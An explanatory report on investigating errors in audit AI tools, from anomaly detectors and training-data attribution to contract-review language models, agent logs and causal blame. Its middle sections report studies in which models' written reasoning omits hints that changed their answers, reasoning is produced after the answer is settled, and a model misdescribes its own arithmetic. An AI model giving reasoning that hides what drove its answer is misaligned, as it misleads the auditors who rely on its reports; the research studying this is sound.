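RESHAPE uses a different test, planting anomalies in the data. A tester who plants an anomaly knows what is wrong with the entry but not exactly why the network scored it as it did, because one strange value can make the network rebuild other fields badly. Altering the detector itself removes that uncertainty.

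A planted rule is usually simpler than anything a network learns, so an explanation method may find the rule and still miss a pattern spread over several fields. The planted rule should therefore resemble the suspected cause. In the invented case, it would lower the score only when the account pair appears with an amount close to £12,000.

### Approximate explanations in audit work

Auditors face extra obstacles in running these tests. Gu and colleagues point to the shortage of well-labelled data in auditing, which leaves few real cases with known answers for checking an explanation. Data preparation can also hide detail. If a program groups all rare accounts under "other", an explanation can refer only to "other", and the investigators may have to re-encode the data and retrain the model to learn more.

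Computing time matters less for an inquiry than for an audit. In the invented case, explaining one entry with 20 seeds and three reference sets takes up to 240,000 scorings instead of 4,000. Doing the same for all 8,000 entries that scored between 0.40 and 0.50 would take up to 1.9 billion.

Some would reply that audit teams don't need this much rigour, because they use an explanation to decide what to check next and then base their conclusion on invoices, bank statements and delivery records. If the explanation wrongly points to the amount, the team wastes some time checking it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations in machine learning generally as signals to use alongside other checks, and the FRC accepts approximate explanations for neural networks.

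The argument holds when an explanation leads the team to do extra work, but not when it narrows the work. Suppose the tool flags an entry and the explanation ranks the posting time first. The team confirms that the bookkeeper was working late and clears the flag without looking at the account pair that raised the score. Because the explanation was wrong, the team has missed a chance to find the fraud, and no later step will correct the mistake.

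A firm can test whether approximate explanations help by varying the order in which its team checks the fields of flagged entries. For some entries, the team starts with the fields the explanation ranks highest, and for others, with fields chosen at random. It still checks every field before clearing an entry. If the explanations sound sensible but do not lead the team to problems sooner, they are not directing the work usefully.

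An inquiry into a past error cannot use this defence, because the explanation of the score is one of its findings. That finding is better supported if investigators report an experiment that others can repeat, including exactly what they changed. For example, they could report that the frozen detector scores the false entry 0.72 when they replace its account pair with any other.

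## Tracing an error to the training data

The detector learned from the entries in the ledger to score the false entry lower because of its account pair. Training-data attribution estimates how an output would differ if the developers had left out particular training examples. The most direct method is to leave out those examples and retrain the detector.

### How repeated fraud comes to look normal

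Training reduces the total rebuilding error over the whole ledger, so learning a pattern reduces the total more when more entries follow it. Suppose a false entry would have a raw error of 0.31 if the network had learned nothing about the pattern, and an adjustment to the weights would cut this to 0.22. The adjustment reduces the total by 0.09 for one such entry and by 36 for 400 of them, which is enough to outweigh small increases in error across thousands of other entries. On the invented detector's scale, it lowers each false entry's score from 0.60 to 0.42, so the detector no longer flags it.

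Repetition does not hide every fraud. The public ledger that Gronewald and colleagues used contains 60 anomalous entries that go through a second bank account, which no genuine entry uses. PCA and two of the autoencoders each ranked all 60 among the 1,000 most suspicious of the ledger's 102,429 entries, so 60 repetitions (0.06% of the ledger) were too few to make the account look normal. The 400 invented entries make up a larger share of their own ledger (0.2%), and genuine entries may use the same account pair. The researchers did not vary the number of repetitions, so it is unclear how many it takes to hide a fraud.

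Deleting duplicates before training would also remove genuine entries, because these can repeat too. In the four client ledgers, between 4% and 20% of postings matched an earlier posting in all ten recorded fields. A manager could also avoid the deletion by changing each amount by a few pence.

Adding data from earlier years may help. The deep model in the FRC's example trains on current and historical data from the company. If the invented firm added two years of 200,000 entries each, with no false entries, the false entries' share would fall from 0.2% to 0.07%. But if the fraud had started in those years, the extra data would contain more examples of it.

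### Labels, test data and unfamiliar businesses

A fraud that nobody caught enters a classifier's training data labelled as genuine. If auditors have caught most frauds with large amounts but few with delayed entries, the classifier learns to treat delayed entries as safe. Collecting more labels in the same way repeats the mistake.

Labels that come from reviewing a tool's own flags narrow the search further. In Gronewald and colleagues' simulated review, between 79% and 91% of the anomalies found in each run were of one kind. When the researchers retrained the model the same way without the reviewer's labels, the range was 57% to 80%. In one run with labels, the number of high-amount anomalies among the 100 reviewed entries fell to 9, compared with 46 in the original model's top 100. Retraining alone accounted for most of that drop, since the matching run without labels found at most 15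 anomalies of any one kind.

Synthetic test data can lead a firm to approve a tool that relies on a quirk of the simulator. In the public ledger, the user who records a payment differs from the one who recorded the invoice in only 1% of normal cases, but in 74% to 100% of anomalous ones, depending on the kind of anomaly. A tool that treated a change of user as suspicious would do well on this ledger, but it would raise a false alarm on nearly every payment in a company that deliberately has different people record invoices and payments.

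A model trained on other companies can fail on a client whose business is different. A model trained only on supermarkets will classify a builder's large, irregular stage payments as unusual, and may classify a false entry as normal if it resembles a shop's daily takings. The FRC suggests that a firm's criteria for using a tool may cover the client's business model. The invented detector was trained on one ledger, so it cannot have learned another company's patterns, but its threshold of 0.50 may be wrong for the retailer if the firm chose it after tests on other companies.

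### Retraining without the suspect entries

The investigators train the invented detector five times on the full ledger and five times on the ledger without the 400 false entries. They use a new random seed for each run and keep every other setting the same. After each run, they score the examined entry with the new network.

| Training data | Scores of the examined entry | Average | Runs that flag it |
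|---|---|---|---|
| With the 400 false entries | 0.38, 0.42, 0.44, 0.47, 0.53 | 0.45 | 1 of 5 |
| Without them | 0.48, 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.71 | 0.61 | 4 of 5 |

The false entries made a miss more likely, but they did not determine the result of any single run. One network trained on all 400 still flagged the entry, and another trained on none of them missed it. If the investigators had trained only once on each ledger, they might have got 0.53 with the false entries and 0.48 without, and concluded that the false entries made the fraud easier to detect.

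Five runs per group is a small sample. If the false entries had no effect and five of the ten runs flagged the entry, at least four of those five would fall in the second group about 10% of the time. With ten runs per group and the same proportions, this would happen about 1% of the time. The scores are stronger evidence because they also show how far each run was from the threshold. Only two of the 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five give the second group an average at least this high, a probability of 0.8%. The investigators should decide which measure to use before they see the results.

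They also need to rule out other explanations:

- **The scale may have moved.** Because each run rescales its errors, the score can rise even if the network rebuilds the false entry no worse than before. The investigators should compare the raw errors as well.
- **Removing any 400 entries might have the same effect.** A third set of runs, without 400 randomly chosen genuine entries, tests this.
- **One false entry might be enough.** The investigators can keep the examined entry and remove only the other 399. If the score still rises, repetition was responsible.

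Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should always compare the range of results from many training runs in this way. In a small example with artificial data, removing one training point changed the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but made the predictions much less certain. Investigators who looked only at averages would overlook the second point.

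### Influence functions

Retraining works well when investigators already suspect a group of entries. Without suspects, they would have to test every entry in turn, which would take 200,000 retrainings for each random seed. Influence functions estimate the result of each retraining from a network the firm has already trained. The method comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues explain in *Under the Influence* (2026).

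Removing a training example z changes the loss on a test item by about

(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- n is the number of training examples, 200,000 in the invented ledger.
- L is the loss, the error that training reduces. For an autoencoder, it is the rebuilding error. The test item is the entry under investigation.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number is the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight increases. ∇L(test) is the same list for the test item, and ᵀ turns it on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
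- H is the Hessian, a square table that records how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing z upsets this balance by ∇L(z)/n, and the weights must shift to restore it. H⁻¹ gives the size and direction of that shift, and ∇L(test) converts it into the change in the test item's loss. In the invented case, a positive result means that removing z would increase the false entry's rebuilding error, so z helped make the entry look normal.

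A toy model shows how the estimate compares with retraining. The model has one weight, θ, which it gives as the amount of every entry in thousands of pounds, and its loss is ½(θ − amount)². Eight training entries are for 10 and two are for 20, so training sets θ to their average, 12, and H is 1. The test item is another entry for 20, with a loss of 32. For removing one of the two large entries, the formula gives

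(1/10) × (−8) × 1 × (−8) = 6.4

Retraining without that entry increases the loss by 7.5, so the estimate for one entry is 15% too low. The estimates for the two entries add up to 12.8, but retraining without both increases the loss by 18, so the estimate for the pair is 29% too low.

When a fraud is repeated, investigators need to know the effect of the false entries as a group. Removing one of the 400 false entries leaves 399 similar ones to train on, so the effect of any single entry is close to zero whether investigators estimate it or retrain the model. They have to add up the estimates for a suspected group, and the total is likely to be less reliable than the individual estimates.

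The formula assumes that removing an example is a small change, that the training loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. Neural networks usually break the last three assumptions. In the toy autoencoder with two features, doubling the encoder's weights and halving the decoder's changed nothing, so the loss is flat in that direction and H has no inverse. To work around this, programs add a small number to each entry on H's diagonal, but Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such repairs move the estimate away from the true effect of removing an example. H is also very large, with about 578 billion entries for a network with 760,000 weights, so practical methods approximate it.

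In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

A newer approach, unrolled differentiation, follows the training run step by step and calculates how a smaller weight on one example would have changed each later step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that it can therefore account for when the example appeared and how large the training steps were. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, it tends to be more accurate than influence functions but requires more computation. They also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate it after long enough training, which may explain why influence functions often work even when their original assumptions fail.

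### Accuracy and cost for language models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared current methods with actual retraining. They trained three language models briefly on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. They measured how the loss changed on 64 other passages and compared the ranking of these changes with each method's predicted ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The times below are for all 64 passages on one high-end graphics processor.

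| Method | 124 million weights | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence (follows the training run), full version | 0.85 in 19 minutes | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, using a sample of the weights | 0.76 in 28 seconds | 0.64 in 103 seconds | 0.63 in 170 seconds |
| EK-FAC (influence function with an approximate H) | 0.66 in 17 seconds | 0.43 in 7 minutes | 0.40 in 57 minutes |
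| TrackStar (influence function with compressed gradients) | 0.52 in 34 seconds | 0.33 in 5 minutes | 0.37 in 6 minutes |

These conditions were favourable because each training run had only 16 updates, and the repeats kept the same starting weights and order of passages, so random seeds added no noise. The researchers also ran influence methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, but measured only speed and memory at that size. AdamW-influence needs the state of the training algorithm at each step, so a firm that saved only the final weights would have to replay the training exactly before using the method.

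Repetition in the training data makes the sources of an output harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, the share that a method called TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that another method, EK-FAC, recovered fell from 70% to 45%. This happens partly because the gradient for a word almost vanishes once the model predicts that word with near certainty, even if the word states the fact. Yu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by changing how they calculated gradients and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document. The same problem could affect an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild a repeated fraud well, because the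 gradient of a squared error also shrinks as the error does.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the most influential examples were relevant to the output. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% contained the fact, and many of the others mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France. The researchers warn that such mistakes could lead to unwarranted blame. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

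Simple searches sometimes work better than influence methods. A standard keyword search did well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, it found one grammatical pattern perfectly but usually did worse than the best influence method. In the invented ledger, sorting the entries by amount and account pair would group the 400 false ones without any gradients. Whichever method investigators use to find a suspect group, they still have to retrain the model without that group before they can blame it for the miss.

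### When a vendor withholds the training data

Without the training data, investigators can neither calculate ∇L(z) nor retrain the model. The FRC accepts that a firm may be unable to get the full development history of a third party's tool, but still expects the firm to document how it made sure that any use of data to train or test the tool complied with law, regulation and professional standards. An independent assurance opinion can serve this purpose, but it does not establish whether the data suited the client. For example, a vendor may be allowed to train on the ledgers of 500 manufacturers, but the resulting model may still work poorly for a retailer.

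The vendor can run the retraining test without handing over the data. The investigators specify which kind of example to leave out, how many times to retrain the model and which entries to score, and the vendor returns only the scores. An independent expert bound by confidentiality can check that the vendor followed the instructions. The vendor may also be willing to disclose a summary of the data, such as the industries and years covered, the number of confirmed frauds and the share of synthetic data.

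If the vendor refuses, the investigators can still test the tool from outside. They can submit versions of a test ledger that contain 1, 20, 100 and 400 copies of the same false entry. If the entry's score falls as the number of copies rises, the tool is probably learning from the submitted ledger or comparing its entries with one another. If the score stays the same, repetition in the client's ledger probably didn't cause the error. If the model no longer learns, they can plant the same errors in ledgers from several industries and see whether it misses more of them in the client's industry.

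They can also train a substitute model on data they are allowed to use. If the model misses the false entry when trained without data from retailers but catches it when that data is included, a lack of retailers in the vendor's training data could explain the error. The test would not show whether the vendor's data actually lacked them.

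## Tracing errors in language-model and agent tools

A language-model tool usually works in several steps, most of which produce text that a person can read. If the firm saved that text, investigators can often find which step introduced a mistake, even without access to the model's weights.

### A side agreement that the tool overlooked

In a second invented case, a manufacturer sells machines to a distributor for £900,000 and records the whole amount as revenue on delivery. The contract makes the sale final, but in a separate letter the manufacturer agrees to take back any machines the distributor has not sold within 12 months. The letter is a side agreement, which changes the terms of the main contract, so the manufacturer may have recorded too much revenue. The audit team's tool reports that the distributor has no right to return the machines.

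The invented tool resembles the contract-review tool in the FRC's 2026 guidance. The FRC's tool splits each contract into passages with fixed identifiers. A language model picks out passages that may indicate risk, then evaluates them using a separate prompt for each kind of risk. Another component turns the results into a score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. The invented tool also has a search step, called retrieval, which passes only the ten best-matching passages to the model, and a final step that writes a summary for the team.

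The same wrong conclusion could arise at any of these steps.

| Step | How the right of return could get lost | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | The letter is a scanned image, and the software that turns images into text produces a blank page | The extracted text, next to the original page |
| Retrieval | The search terms are "return" and "refund", but the letter's wording is "take back", so its passage ranks 14th | The search terms and the ranked list of passages |
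| Prompt | The prompt asks only about clauses in the signed contract | The full prompt, including text that the software added |
| The model's reading | The model receives the passage but classifies it as a repair service | The complete input and raw output of that step |
| Summary | The model identifies the right of return, but the summary leaves it out | The outputs of all the earlier steps |

Investigators should first check the list of uploaded files, because if the manufacturer withheld the letter, no step of the tool could have found it. They then look for the last record that still contains the right of return. If "take back" appears in the extracted text but not in the ten passages, the search missed it.

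Sometimes every step works and the tool still gets the contract wrong. The FRC's tool reviews each contract separately, so if somebody had filed the letter as its own document, a similar tool could evaluate the letter correctly but not connect it to the £900,000 sale. To address this kind of problem, the FRC's example tool for board minutes has an extra step in which the model reviews all the minutes together. A contract can also fall below the score threshold because the firm gave rights of return too little weight.

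If some records are missing, investigators can correct one input and rerun the later steps. Suppose the tool misses the right of return in 19 of 20 runs, but in only 2 of 20 after an investigator types the letter's text into the extracted file. The blank page was therefore the main cause, and the two remaining misses point to a smaller weakness in a later step. If the tool had still missed the right of return in 18 of 20 runs, the investigators would next put the letter's passage directly into the prompt to bypass the search.

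The firm may not hold these records. Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board of the accountancy body ICAEW, points out in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (ICAEW, 2026) that most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products. He would have liked the FRC's guidance to include ideas on working with vendors. A firm that saves only the final summary depends on the vendor for everything in the table's right-hand column.

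### Checking an output against its sources

The FRC's example tools have to cite the passage behind each statement, using the fixed identifiers. This makes inventions easy to catch. If the summary cites clause 14.2 for a £50,000 penalty, the reviewer opens clause 14.2 and checks whether the penalty is there. Readers have caught invented references in court filings and consultants' reports in much the same way. A distortion takes longer to catch because the cited passage exists, and the reviewer has to compare its meaning with the summary's.

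When a tool omits something, a reviewer has no citation to follow. The invented tool could even support "no right of return" with an accurate citation to the clause that makes the sale final. A reviewer who opened that clause would find that it matched the summary, and might become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Checking for omissions also takes more reading than checking for inventions. Suppose the tool reviews 40 contracts of 50 pages each and makes 120 citations. The team can check for inventions by opening the 120 cited passages, but it has to read all 2,000 pages to check for omissions. If it reads only five contracts, chosen at random, it has a 12.5% chance of including the one with the overlooked letter.

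The FRC's two examples deal with this differently. Auditors who use the board-minutes tool must also read the minutes themselves. The contract tool has no such rule. Auditors consider whether its output fits their understanding of the company, but by default nobody reviews its classification of each contract. The FRC therefore treats the tool's performance in certification tests as a good proxy for its performance on audits. Those tests cover different sectors, varied terminology and deliberately ambiguous contracts. How good the proxy is depends on the test contracts. For example, a firm that never included a side agreement in them would have little idea how often its tool misses one.

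A firm can make omissions easier to spot by requiring the tool to classify every passage, including those it labels irrelevant. The wrong classification of the letter then appears as "passage 212: no effect on revenue", which a reviewer can challenge. This does not help if text extraction produced a blank page. Auditors can also ask the distributor to confirm that there are no other terms.

### Reasoning text as an explanation

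Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or along with an answer. The FRC suggests including it in a tool's output, with references to the information considered, so that auditors are less likely to misinterpret the result. Suppose the saved chain of thought in the contract case reads: "The sale is final. There is no refund clause. The distributor therefore has no right of return." Investigators would still have to find out whether the model reached its answer that way.

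*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning text, and unfaithful when the prompt can also affect the answer directly. Unfaithful reasoning text may still look plausible.

Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's reasoning text reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

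Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the cases he analysed, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with model size.

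DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed since 2025, and that his criteria for an acknowledgement were broader. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he applied different criteria to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. One set of results came from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other came from a keyword search, with a panel of three language models judging the cases where the search found nothing.

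| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
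| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Most of the gap for the expert's opinion comes from reasoning that mentions the expert without clearly relying on the opinion. The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search and panel but seventh under the single judge. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the rise from 39% to 74.8% is not good evidence that models have become more faithful.

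The hint about an earlier conversation closely resembles a problem the FRC warns about in audit work, where an auditor may upload a prior-year memo containing outdated information. If last year's memo states that the distributor has no side agreements, that statement could influence this year's output without appearing in the reasoning. The experiments used exam questions, so they don't show how often this happens with contracts.

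These results support keeping the full reasoning text, because a firm that saves only the final answer discards most mentions of the hint. In a rougher count based only on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Another weakness of reasoning traces is that a model may write part of them after settling on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when nine models settled on an answer and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two often differed, usually because the model kept producing reasoning after it had settled. In the contract case, the model could have written the sentence about refund clauses after its answer was fixed.

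### How much the reasoning text is still worth

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that reasoning text is not enough to explain an output without further checks. They distinguish three kinds of failure by how much the text is still worth:

- **The text justifies an answer that a hint produced.** This is actively misleading, because the text describes a process that did not decide the answer.
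- **The text contains an error that the answer does not share.** For example, the reasoning might put the return period at 30 days while the conclusion correctly uses 12 months. The answer is right, but nobody could have reached it by following the text.
- **The text leaves out a shortcut.** What it does contain may still be true, so it is useful if somebody verifies it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that hint experiments exaggerate the problem, because a short text cannot describe everything a large network computes. An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They ran the hint test on three small models, and in at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many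 of the experiments, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

They also generated many responses to each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra responses made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks. This supports their view that some hints go unmentioned because the written reasoning is incomplete, but an inquiry usually has the reasoning from only one run. Investigators can still run the contract tool 20 times and read all 20 texts for possible causes.

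A more direct test is to edit the reasoning. The investigators change "there is no refund clause" to "the manufacturer must take back unsold machines" and have the model complete its answer from there. If the answer is still "no right of return", the edited sentence had little influence on it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats reasoning text as weak evidence when changes to it rarely alter the answer, and as stronger evidence when targeted changes reliably do. It adds that reasoning can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. Some vendors make this test impossible by not letting customers edit the reasoning or by providing only a summary of it.

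### Tracing circuits inside the model

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing, a method for tracing the computation inside a language model. Single units in a language model rarely have a clear meaning, so the method uses a replacement model that is easier to interpret. To build it, the researchers train a second network to imitate the output of certain layers of the original. This network has far more units, called features, but it is trained to use only a few at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a number close to 60.

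For a given prompt, the researchers then copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words each word draws on. They add a correction wherever the replacement model is inexact, so that it gives the same output as the original. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then remove the weak links. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer. They can test the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

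The graphs can contradict a model's account of its own reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph contained features for ordinary addition and features that worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. In another example, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The written derivation appeared to arrive at 4, but the analysis indicated that the model had chosen an intermediate value by working backwards from the hint.

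Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that the method's graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to some parts of the text more than others. This matters in a contract tool, where the error may be that the model gave too little attention to one letter.

An audit firm that uses a hosted model cannot run circuit tracing. The method requires the model's weights and the values its units take on each prompt, but a hosted service usually returns only text. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers has access to both, although it would still have to train or obtain a replacement model and find specialists to interpret the graphs. The published examples mostly use short prompts, whereas a single contract can run to tens of pages.

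### Changing the prompt and watching the answer

Firms that use hosted models can still investigate errors by changing the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system finds an unexpected response, proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

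Another of their examples is closer to audit work. A model that had to use a tool but had no file invented a file name because it was instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A contract tool that must answer only "yes" or "no" could go wrong in a similar way, because it could not report that an appendix is unreadable.

A full investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost roughly $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes, so they treat only the measured results of the edits as reliable. They also gave a language model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of which edits would change the behaviour. Circuit tracing was not among the three, but the result is a reason to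 run the experiment even when a firm has access to a model's internals.

In the contract case, the investigators could change "take back" to "accept the return of" and run the tool 30 times with each wording. If the misses fell from 27 to 2, the wording would be a cause. They would still need the search records to tell whether the wording affected retrieval or the model's reading of the text.

*AuditCopilot*, the study that tried language models on ledgers, includes a similar experiment. The model that raised only 32 false alarms on the real company's data had a prompt that included the Isolation Forest's verdict on each entry. When Kadir and colleagues removed the verdict, the model raised 1,973. The comparison is not exact, because the counts add up to 5,300 entries without the verdict and 5,000 with it, but 300 extra entries are far too few to explain the increase.

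The low number of false alarms therefore depended heavily on another detector. Kadir and colleagues also warn that the explanation the model writes for each decision may not faithfully reflect how it decides. An explanation could mention only an unusual amount and leave out the detector's verdict, just as reasoning text leaves out hints. Investigators can test for this by switching the verdict in the prompt while keeping the entry the same. If the invented retailer's auditor had passed its detector's results to a language model, the model would have received 400 false entries labelled "normal", and one mistake could have produced two clearances that appeared independent.

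### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

An agent chooses some of its own steps, so the sequence can differ between runs. The FRC warns that during long runs, the system may repeatedly compress its record of the task to fit the model's limited input, and each compression can alter the goal slightly. "Find all agreements with the distributor" might become "review the distributor's contract" by the time the agent searches the files.

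*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run may contain hundreds of steps and that a single early decision may have caused the failure. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the cause. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. For each failure, the task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

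The definition is causal, but three experts chose the recorded answers by reading the logs and using their judgement, rather than by correcting each suspected step and running the system again. They spent about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers, and they settled those by discussion. A program that disagrees with a recorded answer may therefore sometimes be right.

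The researchers tried giving a language model the whole log at once, having it check one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for naming the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps, so a program can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right.

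Results have since improved, but not enough to rely on. In *DeFA* (2026), a step-by-step search used as a baseline found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When cases and came within three steps in about 60%. An investigator could use such a program to decide which part of a log to read first, but not to establish the cause.

Newer collections determine the correct answers differently. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step, and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the cause much more certain than when three people read a log. However, inserted errors may be easier to recognise than those agents make themselves, so a program's score on them may overstate how well it would do in a real inquiry.

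*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for more than one step to have contributed to a run's failure. In an agent version of the contract tool, a planning agent limits the search at step 3 to the folder of signed contracts, although the letter is in the correspondence folder. At step 19, a checking agent reports that the search was complete. Correcting either step would have uncovered the letter. Under the rule used for Who&When, only step 3 counts as the cause because it came first, but investigators also need to know why the check at step 19 failed.

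The investigators can test both steps by replaying the run. They restore the saved state just before step 3, replace the instruction with one that covers both folders, and let the agents continue. Then they do the same at step 19, replacing the confirmation with a request to search the correspondence. They run each replay many times, along with replays in which they change nothing. If the letter turns up in 17 of 20 replays after either correction but in only 1 of 20 without a correction, both steps contributed. The restored state has to include the files and search results as they were during the audit.

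## Separating the tool's part from the reviewer's part

In the agent's run, correcting either of two steps would have uncovered the letter. But correcting only one fault in the retailer's audit might not have exposed the fraud, because another could still have hidden it.

Suppose the inquiry also finds that the team had switched off a rules-based check in the audit software because it raised too many false alarms. The check covered certain account pairs in large manual entries and would have flagged all 400 false entries. Suppose it finds, too, that the reviewer who followed up on flags tended to accept whatever explanation the company's managers gave.

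### One fault at a time

With the check on, the 400 entries would have gone to the reviewer, who would have asked the manager about them. The manager had posted them and would have had an answer ready. If the reviewer would have accepted that answer, the fraud would have stayed hidden, so the missing flag is not a but-for cause of the failure to detect it. The detector's miss is not a but-for cause either, because a score of 0.60 would have sent the same entries to the same reviewer.

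The reviewer's habit is not a but-for cause either. With the check off and no flags from the detector, a more sceptical reviewer would have had nothing to question. None of the detector, the team and the reviewer is a but-for cause on its own, although a sceptical reviewer would have uncovered the fraud if the check had been on.

The result depends on what the reviewer would have done, and a tendency can't establish that with certainty. Still, 400 similar entries would not have given the reviewer 400 separate chances to become suspicious, because one explanation, such as a recurring supplier rebate, could have accounted for all of them.

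### Overdetermination and pre-emption

An outcome is overdetermined when more causes are present than it needed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so no individual vote counts as a cause under the but-for test.

In pre-emption, one cause acts first and keeps another from acting. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her throw, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it.

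The audit looks more like the bottle case than the election. Nobody flagged the false entries, so the reviewer never accepted a false explanation of them. The reviewer's habit of accepting explanations therefore did not contribute to the error, just as the second rock did not help break the bottle because the first had already broken it.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, keeps the but-for test but applies it while holding parts of the story fixed. The analyst first writes a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, a fact X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

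1. Both X = x and φ really happened.
2. For some set W of other variables, changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. This keeps out irrelevant additions, such as a sneeze at the moment somebody dropped a lit cigarette.

In symbols, the second condition is

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where x′ is the alternative value of X, w stands for the actual values of W, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur. If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.

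A simple model of the audit has three faults. D means that the detector missed the entries, S that the team had switched off the check, and R that the reviewer would accept the manager's explanation of any flag. The fraud stays undetected (U) if there is no flag or if the reviewer would dismiss one:

U = (D and S) or R

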